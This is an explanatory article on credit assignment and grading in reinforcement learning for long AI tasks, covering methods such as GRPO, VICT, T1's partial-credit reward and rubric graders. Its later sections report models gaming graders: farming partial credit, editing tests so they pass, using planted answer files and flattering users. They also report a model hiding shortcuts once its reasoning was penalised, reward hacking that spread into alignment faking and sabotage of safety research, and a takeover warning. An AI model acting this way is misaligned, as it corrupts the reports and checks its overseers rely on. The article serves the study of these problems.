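The 16K agent that broke a working program over a formatting flaw did most of the job well, then made one bad decision. Standard training makes every step of a failed attempt like this less likely, including the good ones. Working out which steps caused a success or failure is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as attempts get longer.

Suppose a model takes on a programming job that would take a person two days. Its attempt has 1,000 steps, each a command or an edit. In the first hour it decides to store all the data in a single file. The other 999 steps are sound, but the tests fail because the finished program has to serve several users at once and a single file can't support that. GRPO gives all 1,000 steps the same negative advantage.

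Training can still reinforce the right steps on average. Suppose half of the model's attempts choose the single file and always fail, while the other half choose a database and succeed 40% of the time. The mean reward is 0.2, so without dividing by the standard deviation, a success gets an advantage of +0.8 and a failure gets −0.2. Attempts that choose the database then get an average advantage of 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = +0.2, and those that choose the file get −0.2. A step that makes no difference to the result averages zero. But 60% of the database attempts fail for other reasons, and each of those failures makes the model less likely to choose the database, so the averages only emerge over many attempts.

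*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a single step decided the result. Two versions of a model had to write one file that works as both a Python program and a C program. Both wrote a correct file, but one version left a compiled test program in the folder, where the grader expected only the file itself. That version got a reward of 0 instead of 1 because it didn't run one command to delete the test program.

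### Why longer attempts need more averaging

The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. The update is therefore a sum too:

Δθ ∝ A × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here g₁ is the direction that makes the first step more likely, g₂ is the same for the second, and T is the number of steps. If a step makes no difference to the result, its contribution averages zero over many attempts but isn't zero in any single one, so it adds only noise. These contributions point in more or less random directions, so their variances add. If one step decides the result, an attempt ten times as long contains the same signal and about ten times the variance.

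Averaging over N attempts divides the variance by N. For a task with ten times as many steps, a developer therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to get an equally accurate update. Each attempt is also ten times as long, so the model has to generate about a hundred times as much text. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would take 100 times as many attempts and 10,000 times as much text.

This idealized calculation assumes that the pass rate stays the same, that every step adds a similar amount of noise, and that only one step is decisive, though real projects usually have more than one. But it matches the Epoch AI researcher's theoretical result that the number of samples grows in proportion to the horizon. The remedies below are all meant to remove some of the noise by giving different steps different advantages.

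### Grading each step

The most direct remedy is a second model that grades every step, known as a process reward model. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in mathematics solutions as good, bad or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of many solutions to each test problem. Its pick was correct 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The team used the grades only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

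DeepSeek tried step-level grading while developing R1 but gave it up, partly because models learned to exploit the graders. Steps are also hard to define in general reasoning, and hard to check for correctness, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. DeepSeek still found such graders useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computing in large training runs.

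Judging whether a step is correct is especially hard on long tasks. For example, an expert reviewing the first hour's work might not object to storing data in a single file, since that is fine for many programs. A developer could do without an expert by restarting from each step several times and counting how often the continuations succeed. Grading a single attempt at the 1,000-step job with eight continuations from every step would take 8,000 partial attempts, equivalent to about 4,000 full ones.

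In 2026, researchers often present it as an advantage that their method needs no step-level reward model. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, list annotation costs and exploitation as the drawbacks of such models. Their alternative is to show the model one of its own successful attempts and measure how much this changes its predictions for each token of another attempt. A token whose prediction hardly changes was probably routine. They multiply each token's share of the update by

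D ÷ (D + c)

where D is the size of the change and c is a value that about three-quarters of the tokens fall below. Those tokens get less than half their usual weight, while the grade still determines whether the attempt as a whole becomes more or less likely.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, this improved results by 8.1% over GRPO across five benchmarks in mathematics, code and agent tasks. But the weighting only applies when at least two attempts in a group succeed, so the method helps least when successes are rare. With one success it reverts to ordinary GRPO, and with none it gives a small bonus to attempts that differ from a randomly chosen one.

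### Estimating success midway

A value function estimates, at any point in an attempt, what reward the attempt will end with. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that he expects value functions to matter because they let a model learn before an attempt is over. He compared this to chess, where a player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Similarly, a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach and finds it unpromising could learn straight away not to choose that approach in similar situations. Sutskever added that training without a value function can achieve the same results, but more slowly. On long tasks, the slower training could be too expensive.

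In the programming example, suppose the estimate is 0.6 before the model chooses the single file and 0.1 afterwards. There are two basic ways to turn these estimates into advantages. The first gives each step the change in the estimate that it produces. The bad choice gets −0.5 and nearly every other step gets about zero, which is what a developer would want. The second subtracts the estimate just before a step from the final reward. The attempt ends with a reward of 0, so every step up to and including the bad choice gets −0.6, and every later step gets −0.1. The later steps are penalized only slightly, but the earlier steps are penalized as much as the mistake itself. PPO has a setting, λ, that moves between the first method (λ = 0) and the second (λ = 1).

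The first method is more precise but depends entirely on the estimates being right. *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a blog post by a reinforcement learning researcher, explains that when a value function learns from its own later estimates, each estimate inherits the error in the next one, and the errors accumulate over the task.

The researcher's team tested this on simulated robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps, with up to 1,000 times as much data as usual. None of the standard methods solved all the tasks. Only shortening the chain of estimates helped substantially, for example by looking several steps ahead instead of one. Relying on the final reward largely avoids the accumulated errors but brings back the noise. Training language models is a different setting, but it involves the same trade-off.

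Value functions for language models are also hard to train and take a lot of compute. The critic, which estimates the values, is the large second network that GRPO does without. In the *Nature* version of its paper, DeepSeek adds that reasoning models often revise what they wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final one.

An untrained critic can be much worse than none. Yang and colleagues measured the quality of theirs with

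EV = 1 − variance of (reward − estimate) ÷ variance of reward

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Their critic started at −33.6, meaning its errors varied about 35 times as much as the rewards did. It stayed below zero for 30 of the 58 recorded steps, adding noise to the updates instead of removing it. For their main run, they started with a critic saved from earlier training on a different set of tasks. It never scored below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

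A critic that scores 0.8 may still be unable to tell good steps from bad ones. Some tasks in the main run offered far higher rewards than others, and a critic could predict much of the variation just by recognizing the task. In earlier runs with a smaller model, the team got the critic to predict better, but the model's rewards didn't improve. When nearly every attempt at a hard task gets zero, the critic can only learn to predict zero.

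### Comparing attempts that share a state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, or GiGPO (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), compares actions directly, so it needs no critic. In a simulated house, different attempts at a task often reach the same situation, such as standing in front of a closed fridge with an apple in hand. GiGPO collects the actions taken from that situation and compares what followed. If opening the fridge usually led to success and walking away usually didn't, opening it gets a positive advantage and walking away a negative one. Later rewards count for less, which favours actions that lead to success quickly. GiGPO adds this advantage for each action to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

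The comparison takes almost no extra computation, because it reuses attempts the model has already made. But it only works when exactly the same situation recurs. This is common in a house with a few rooms, whereas two attempts at a two-day programming job would hardly ever arrive at identical files.

Several successors loosen this requirement. ProxMO groups situations that are similar in meaning, SALT builds a graph of the attempts and uses it to separate shared steps from those where the attempts diverge, and HCAPO has a model judge in hindsight how useful each action was. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *VICT* that similar situations can differ in a fact that decides the result, such as how two nearly identical versions of a program store data.

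Other methods create the comparison deliberately, by saving the state at an uncertain decision and running several continuations from there, so that everything before the decision is the same. This is the cleanest test of a decision, but if the decision comes in the first hour of a two-day job, each continuation takes nearly as much time and compute as a full attempt.

### Tracing credit through the grader's checks

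Many graders check several facts and then report a single number. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the grader checks whether the agent bought the right kind of product, with the right features and options, within the budget. Verifier-instrumented credit tracing (VICT), published in August 2026, keeps the results of the separate checks and uses them to assign credit:

1. A programmer splits the grader into its checks and writes a rule that combines them into the original score. VICT uses the checks only if the combined scores match the grader's on a set of test attempts, some of them deliberately altered.
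2. Software searches the log of each attempt and links an action to a check if the action changed the relevant fact, revealed it or made it final. Opening a page that shows the price counts towards the budget check, and clicking "buy" counts towards every check that the purchase settles.
3. The software looks for a small set of checks that decided the result. For a good attempt, these are checks whose failure would have lowered the score. For a bad one, they are checks whose repair would have raised it. This only requires recalculating the score, without running the attempt again.
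4. Actions linked to the decisive checks get a correction, which VICT limits so that it can't swamp the grade for the whole attempt.

The last step has the form

A_final = A_attempt + w × clip(A_check, −c, c)

where w sets the weight of the correction and "clip" keeps it between −c and c. If the software finds no reliable link, it makes no correction. In the programming example, the failed test with several users could lead back to the edits that set up the file, provided the log shows which edits those were.

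Li and colleagues compare success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form:

| Method | Basis for crediting steps | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | Repeated states | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| SALT | Graph of attempts | 77.8% | 76.2% |
| HCAPO | Judgement in hindsight | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| VICT | The grader's checks | 93.7% | 83.6% |

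One variant of VICT, which linked actions to checks at random, scored 79.4% and 67.3%, only slightly better than GRPO. Another variant, which rewarded every satisfied check without tracing it to particular actions, scored 88.6% and 78.2%. About two-thirds of VICT's improvement over GRPO therefore came from rewarding satisfied checks, and the rest from working out which actions satisfied them.

Splitting a grader took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of a programmer's time, and training took 12% to 17% longer on these two benchmarks. Those are small additions, but the tasks are short, with limits of 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. On customer-service tasks, which have more checks, the software more often failed to find a reliable link. A link also doesn't prove that an action caused the result. The method works only if the grader is a program that a person can split into parts, and if the facts it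 checks appear in the log.

### T1's reward for every passed check

T1, which the Chinese company Tencent published in September 2026, tests partial credit on a much larger scale. It is a 122-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3.5 that works in a Linux terminal and can take more than 300 turns on a task. Training it with partial credit required tasks with checks that software could count separately.

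*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company produced them, starting with 639 existing terminal tasks. A language model first made a task's solution longer, then changed the environment and the checks to match, and rewrote the instructions last. Software ran the new solution in a fresh environment and kept the task only if the solution passed the checks. Accepted tasks became the starting points for the next round. In a small trial, 74% of new tasks passed, compared with 55% when the model wrote the instructions first.

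Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about five cents each, and the median solution grew from 67 lines to 374. On tasks from the last round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a 2.5% chance of finding a full solution in four tries, but it passed about 17% of the checks on average. An all-or-nothing reward would give nearly all of those attempts the same failing score.

Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they began training. Most attempts failed and received zero reward, however much of the task they had completed. An earlier run with all-or-nothing rewards, on another collection of tasks, had raised the original model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.8% to 47.2%, but the model reached 49.4% by imitating successful attempts.

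The team then selected 15,000 of the new tasks. It used a language model to reject tasks with hidden requirements, leaked tests, easy shortcuts or weak checks. The reward was

r = P ÷ 20

where P is the number of checks passed. About nine tasks in ten had no more than 20 checks, and the median was four. Yang and colleagues used the number of checks instead of the fraction because they had designed harder tasks to have more of them. Passing 10 checks out of 20 earns 0.5, while passing 2 out of 4 earns 0.1.

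The reward still arrives only at the end. It measures how far an attempt got but not which steps got it there, so T1 relies on its critic for that, with λ set to 1. Training began from the model that had learned by imitation:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks solved) | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (tasks solved) | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal Bench (average partial credit) | 23.6% | 27.9% |

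On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rate rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the reward. Yang and colleagues point out that the all-or-nothing run also used different tasks, a different starting model and a less stable training setup. Careful task selection probably wasn't the main reason, because a run with the new reward on all 37,484 tasks reached 59.9%. VICT provides clearer evidence for partial credit because its comparison changed only how the checks were used, but its tasks are far shorter.

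The team also tried GRPO with the same tasks and reward, and it scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 training steps. They blame groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, and the need to repeat each long task several times and wait for the slowest attempt. But the successful run was ahead by only four of the 89 tasks after 10 steps and made its biggest gains after step 60, so we can't conclude from two early measurements that GRPO would have failed.

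T1's training also discarded some of the long attempts that partial credit was meant to help with. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, the software started 560 at each training step, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task.

### Farming partial credit

Partial credit changes what training optimizes for. Under T1's reward, an attempt that passes 19 of 20 checks earns 0.95, even if the one failure makes the result useless, while an attempt that fully completes a task with four checks earns 0.2. The final check is worth no more than the first, so finishing earns no bonus. An earlier version of the reward did include one, giving 1 for a complete solution and at most 0.4 for a partial one.

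In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, attempts kept getting longer as the model tried to pass a few more checks. The larger model's attempts rose from about 10 turns to 21 during training and then levelled off. But in testing, with a higher limit, T1 averaged 94 turns per task, up from 32 before reinforcement learning. On six tasks that it failed, T1 took between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had more generous limits on input and reasoning, took between 6 and 40 turns on the same tasks.

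Attempts can get longer for reasons other than farming. In one run, the agent's summaries of its own history failed 98% of the time because of a faulty setting. The agent then repeated work it had already finished, and the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can reward progress at each step without changing which strategy is best. The designer gives every state a progress score, Φ, and adds the change in Φ to the reward for each step. An agent that makes progress, undoes it and makes it again gains nothing from the repetition. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of every attempt, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt at a task.

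For the same reason, this kind of reward is useless to a method that compares only the totals of whole attempts, such as GRPO. Eight failed attempts would still have identical totals. It can help a method that gives each step its own advantage, but there it serves much the same purpose as a value function. If a model never finishes a task and the developer grades only whole attempts, the developer has to reward something other than finishing, which makes farming possible.

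### Penalties on written reasoning

The checks in T1 and VICT examine what an agent did, such as which files it left behind or which product it bought. Training with a grader that reads the reasoning trace can change what the model writes without improving its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

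According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run, so the penalty hadn't stopped the behaviour. In a similar run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty had made the model stop discussing them. This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

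A step-level reward model that grades the reasoning would create similar pressure at every step. The agent could learn to write steps that look sound, whether or not they led to the result. On a two-day job, developers could lose the clearest record of why the agent chose the single file in the first hour.

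## Grading long work

Every method of dividing credit among the steps of an attempt assumes that the final grade is right. That assumption is less likely to hold on many long tasks, though length alone isn't the cause. A mathematician can spend weeks on a proof that a computer checks in minutes, while colleagues may argue for years about the advice in a one-page memo on entering a new market that took a manager an afternoon to write. Grading is easy when somebody can state exactly what counts as success and the finished work contains everything needed to check it.

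Graders that can judge a wider range of work tend to cost more or make more mistakes:

| Grader | Suitable work | Cost of one grade | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a known answer | Calculations, factual questions | Almost nothing | Right answers from wrong reasoning |
| Proof checker | Formal mathematics | A little computing | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
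| Test suite | Software | Seconds to hours of computing | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Model with written criteria | Reports, plans, advice | A few model calls | Work that only looks good |
| Human expert | Most professional work | Often an hour or more | Disagreement between experts |
| Real outcome | Anything people act on | The cost of acting on the work | Luck and outside events |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks checks by how hard they are to pass without being correct. Formal proofs come first and a model's own opinion comes last. Test suites rank above human experts, because an author can persuade an expert to accept incorrect work. This ordering suits training, because a model makes thousands of attempts and is rewarded for any trick that gets past the grader.

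### Proofs, answers and tests

Proof checkers such as Lean are the most reliable graders. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A longer proof takes longer to check, but the check is just as reliable. However, as Ding and colleagues point out, the program can't confirm that the formal statement being proved means what the mathematician intended. Experts can carefully examine the wording of one famous problem, but a developer who translates a huge number of problems into formal language for training has to rely mostly on software to check the translations.

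Comparing a final answer with a known one takes even less work, and it was enough for most of R1-Zero's training. But a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still get full marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of written grading criteria, describes work that addresses this with criteria that penalize spurious steps in mathematical solutions.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results against the expected ones, so passing it shows only that the program works on those inputs. Larger programs leave more room for untested behaviour. A program with 20 on/off settings has about a million combinations, so a thousand tests that each try one combination cover about 0.1% of them. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an industry report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, observe that heavy use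 of tests in training makes models focus on passing tests instead of writing good code. Tests can also fail good work, as when one version of Tencent's model lost its whole reward because of a leftover file.

### Rubrics as rewards

Most professional work has no answer key or test suite. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of written criteria for one task. A language model checks which criteria the work meets and turns the result into a reward.

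Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this on medicine and science. One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are to use the right formula and to recommend a safe dose. Three more are important, one is optional, and one guards against a common pitfall. In the simpler version of the method, the reward is

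r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. The weights are 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The seven weights in the example add up to 5.3, so an answer that met every criterion except the safe dose would earn 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or 0.81. That is a high grade for an answer that lacks the thing the doctor needed. In the other version, the grading model reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10, which avoids fixed weights and worked better overall.

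The team used about 20,000 questions in each field and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO and 16 attempts per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the attempts against rubrics. For comparison, the team trained the same model on scores that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians wrote criteria for, and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench results, so part of that gain could reflect biases in its grading. This can't explain the gain on GPQA Diamond, because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

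A smaller experiment shows where the improvement comes from. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, grader has a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
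| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about 8 points to the plain score when used alone, and 12 when used together. Breaking a judgement into small questions helps, and so does giving the grader knowledge that the model in training lacks. For a long project, whoever supplies that knowledge has to know what good work would contain before the model has done it.

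The software limited these answers to only 3,584 tokens, and Gunjal and colleagues leave agent tasks for later research. Longer answers give this kind of grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly objects to 1% of sound statements, it will raise at least one false objection to about 10% of flawless answers that contain ten statements, and to 87% of flawless reports that contain 200. A more lenient grader would make fewer false objections but miss more real errors. Developers can ask the grader about fewer and broader points, but each broad point takes more judgement to settle.

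Developers use rubrics for longer work. According to Patel and AJ, OpenAI trained Deep Research partly on tasks with known answers and partly on tasks that another model graded with a rubric.

### Grading the plan instead of the project

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in the Meta paper *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans without waiting for the research to be done. They reasoned that an experienced adviser can often find the faults in a plan before anyone carries it out.

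The tasks came from 6,872 published machine-learning papers. For each paper, a language model wrote a description of the problem the researchers had faced, a rubric of ten things a good plan must include, and a reference solution. The model in training received only the problem. One problem was to design a system that improves the instructions for software tools by observing how language models use them, and one item in its rubric was a way to decide when to stop revising the instructions.

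The grader was a frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3-30B, with access to the rubric. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving specific detail and overlooking no flaws. A criterion counted only if that part violated none of them. The reward was the share of criteria that counted, minus a penalty if the plan ran over 750 words. In early experiments without the limit, plans grew much longer during training, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion and because grading models tend to favour length.

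The team then had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 problems. Three experts reviewed each problem, spending up to 45 minutes each, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They also judged 84% of the rubric criteria to be necessary for a good plan. But training had made the plans more complicated as well as more thorough, and the trained model won only 44% of comparisons on how clear the plan was to carry out and 36% on feasibility.

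This is good evidence that rubric training can improve work that no program can check, and that the grader needn't be stronger than the model it trains. But the experiment avoids the hardest part of grading long work, because each plan fits on a page or two and nobody carried out the weeks or months of research it describes. A model trained this way might learn what a good plan contains without learning to notice, weeks into the work, that the plan has failed.

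### What an expert's grade costs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best public source on what it takes to grade a day's professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and some take weeks. Graders have to open and inspect the results, which are documents, spreadsheets, slides, designs and other files.

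Other experts from the same occupation compare the results without being told who or what produced them. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI collected three results per task from each model and had three experts judge each result. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

Even with that much care, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. If each judgement is simply right or wrong and experts make mistakes independently, this implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A grade with that accuracy carries at most about a third of a bit of information, compared with one bit for a perfect pass/fail grade. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, but would cost three times as much. Some of the disagreement surely reflects differences of taste,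 and where it does, there is no single correct grade for extra experts to reveal.

Suppose a developer wants to train on tasks like these and pays an expert to spend an hour grading each attempt. The public GDPval tasks take an average of 9.5 hours and are worth $398 at the median wages for each occupation, or about $42 an hour. Grading 10,000 attempts would take 10,000 hours and cost $420,000. The table applies the same rate to runs of other sizes, counting 2,000 hours as a working year:

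| Attempts | Comparable to | Cost of grading | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | One training step of R1-Zero or T1 | $21,500 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | About 20 such steps | $420,000 | 5 |
| 30,720 | T1's first 60 steps | $1.3 million | 15 |
| 5.3 million | All of R1-Zero's training | $224 million | 2,660 |

The real costs would be higher, because experts this experienced earn more than the median, and getting three opinions per attempt would triple every figure. A large developer could still easily afford $420,000. Finding the people is harder, since each step would need 64 suitable experts for a full day before the next one could begin. The grades would also apply only to those attempts, so the experts would have to start again with the different work the model produced after the next update.

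Developers therefore prefer to spend experts' time on something they can reuse. If a rubric takes five hours to write, 10,000 hours would produce 2,000 rubrics, and a model could apply each one to any number of attempts. Patel and AJ report that in 2025 AI companies were already hiring scientists with doctorates to write rubrics, and that OpenAI used more than 260 physicians to write the criteria for HealthBench. Developers can also train a model to imitate experts' judgements, as OpenAI did for GDPval. Its automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

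Grading work by its real outcomes, such as a company's sales, could reduce the need for expert graders, but outcomes often arrive long after the work ends, and they can mislead. A strategy that doubled sales might have failed in a recession. Even physical experiments need interpretation. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new materials. Later researchers questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

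### Why training finds a grader's flaws

A grader's random mistakes mostly slow training. If the grader wrongly passes 5% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of successes, a success earns an average reward of 0.95 and a failure earns 0.05. The difference is 0.9 instead of 1, so training still makes successful attempts more likely.

The same grader is much less useful when successes are rare. If a model succeeds in 2% of 1,000 attempts at a long task, the grader passes 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so 72% of the passes go to failed work. Random mistakes cancel out over enough attempts, but the developer needs many more attempts to distinguish the real successes from the noise.

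Grading mistakes do serious damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 exploits a flaw that always produces a pass. In a test, this raises the model's score by about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice. In training, the exploiting attempts get a high advantage every time, while honest attempts mostly fail. If each round multiplies the odds of exploiting the flaw by 1.5, about half of all attempts will exploit it after 17 rounds. The model doesn't need to understand the grader, because training reinforces whatever scores well, which is also how R1-Zero learned to check its work and backtrack. Earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend is called reward hacking.

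Goel and colleagues saw a mild form of this. The grader's scores for the research plans kept rising during training, but after about step 120 they began to differ from the judgments of Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model that wasn't used in training. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. The team used the version of the model from step 100. That solution requires a better grader, and a company training the world's most capable model may have no such grader except human experts.

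Commercial models have exploited graders in cruder ways. Patel and AJ report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes changed a program's tests so that they passed, instead of fixing the program. For Claude 4, Anthropic reduced such behaviour by improving the training environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring for exploits. Models can also exploit graders based on people's preferences. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's well-known flattery partly to training on users' preferences.

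Longer work creates more opportunities for this. An agent with days of computer access can affect more of the files and records that the grader relies on, and a long report has more places to hide a weak result. The developer also has more to inspect when looking for exploits.

### Effects beyond the graded task

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack can change how a model behaves in other situations. Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with graders the models could exploit. The models learned to exploit them, and also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to share their developers' values and sabotage safety research, none of which the training had rewarded. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes the study and repeats its central experiment.

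Jose and Stastny, who work with the AI safety organization Redwood Research, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests and told it about ways to exploit them. In the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, it was doing so in nearly every attempt by the end of training, which took only 24 steps. Its misbehaviour in unrelated scenarios, such as framing a colleague for a violation, rose at the same time, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

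One remedy in Anthropic's study was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to other behaviour, perhaps because cheating with permission isn't a sign of a dishonest character. This worked for Jose and Stastny too, although they note that another team's replication found no measurable benefit. They also tried first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking in a good light. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, but became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

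A later study by Anthropic found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), the company trained a version of Claude on the worst environments it could find. The model cheated on many other graded tasks, but when it saw no grader, it behaved as well as the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved on such requests only when researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. How far the effects spread therefore seems to depend on the model and the training, and nobody can yet predict it well.

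Recent measurements of how often models cheat differ widely. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%. *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, from the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, reports much higher rates from a September 2026 test by the Center for AI Safety, in which researchers hid a file with the answer in each task and recorded whether models used it. The rates ranged from 48% for OpenAI's Astra to 82% for Grok 4.6.

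The two tests covered different model versions. The second also didn't explicitly forbid using the file, so some of what it counted as cheating was arguably fair. The second test's breakdown by task is more relevant to long work. Claude Fable 5.1 used the planted answers in 5% of games but in every task that involved writing a complex report or answering knowledge questions.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, considers this pattern very dangerous. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures, with an introduction that summarizes his reasoning about training. Current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and penalties sometimes teach them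 to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If that continues as models grow more capable, people who try to correct them could become an obstacle to a high score.

Christiano says that he has no quantitative model behind the warning and that any probability is a subjective opinion. The evidence for the first part of his argument is fairly strong, since several experiments show models learning to exploit their graders. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning also showed that a penalty can hide a behaviour without stopping it. It is much less certain that this would lead to a takeover. The habit would have to spread well beyond graded tasks, which happened in one of Anthropic's studies and hardly at all in the other, and developers would have to fail to fix the problem in more capable models.

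### Whether checking is easier than doing

The standard reply to these problems is that a model can grade work better than it can produce it, just as most people can tell a good meal from a bad one without being able to cook a good one. If this holds for long work, each generation of models could grade the next, and the shortage of expert time wouldn't matter much.

Mathematics fits this reply well, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows. Meta's experiment supports it for less formal work. Its grader was no more capable than the model it trained, but it had a rubric that a model had drawn from a finished paper. GDPval supports the reply in a weaker sense, since experts took a little over an hour to judge a result and several hours to produce one.

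Automated graders are cheaper than human experts, but they often disagree with them. Goel and colleagues had a panel of three leading models judge the same pairs of research plans as the human experts. Agreement between the two groups was 0.297 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance would produce 50% agreement, this corresponds to about 65%, close to the 66% that OpenAI's automated grader reached on GDPval. Grades like these can show which of two models is better over hundreds of tasks, and they can train a model up to a point, but they don't reliably show whether a particular report is right.

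Grading models also share biases with the models they grade. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models gave higher scores to text that they recognized as their own, and audits in which AI reviewers inflated the scores of AI-written papers and rewarded overconfident claims. A panel of models reduces this bias only to the extent that its members differ, and models trained on similar data may miss the same mistakes.

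Much of this research used models that are now one to three years old. Better models are probably better graders, but the work they have to grade is also becoming longer and harder. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano expects people to rely increasingly on AI to review other AI, because large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow. He calls training on human feedback "extremely difficult to scale" and thinks it will probably break down at some point.

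The idea that work is easier to judge than to do assumes that the finished product contains everything the grader needs. A proof does, but someone reading a report on a month of experiments can't tell from the text whether the agent ran the experiments as described, or ran 40 of them and reported only the best one. Checking this may mean repeating much of the work, in which case grading takes nearly as much effort as doing the task.

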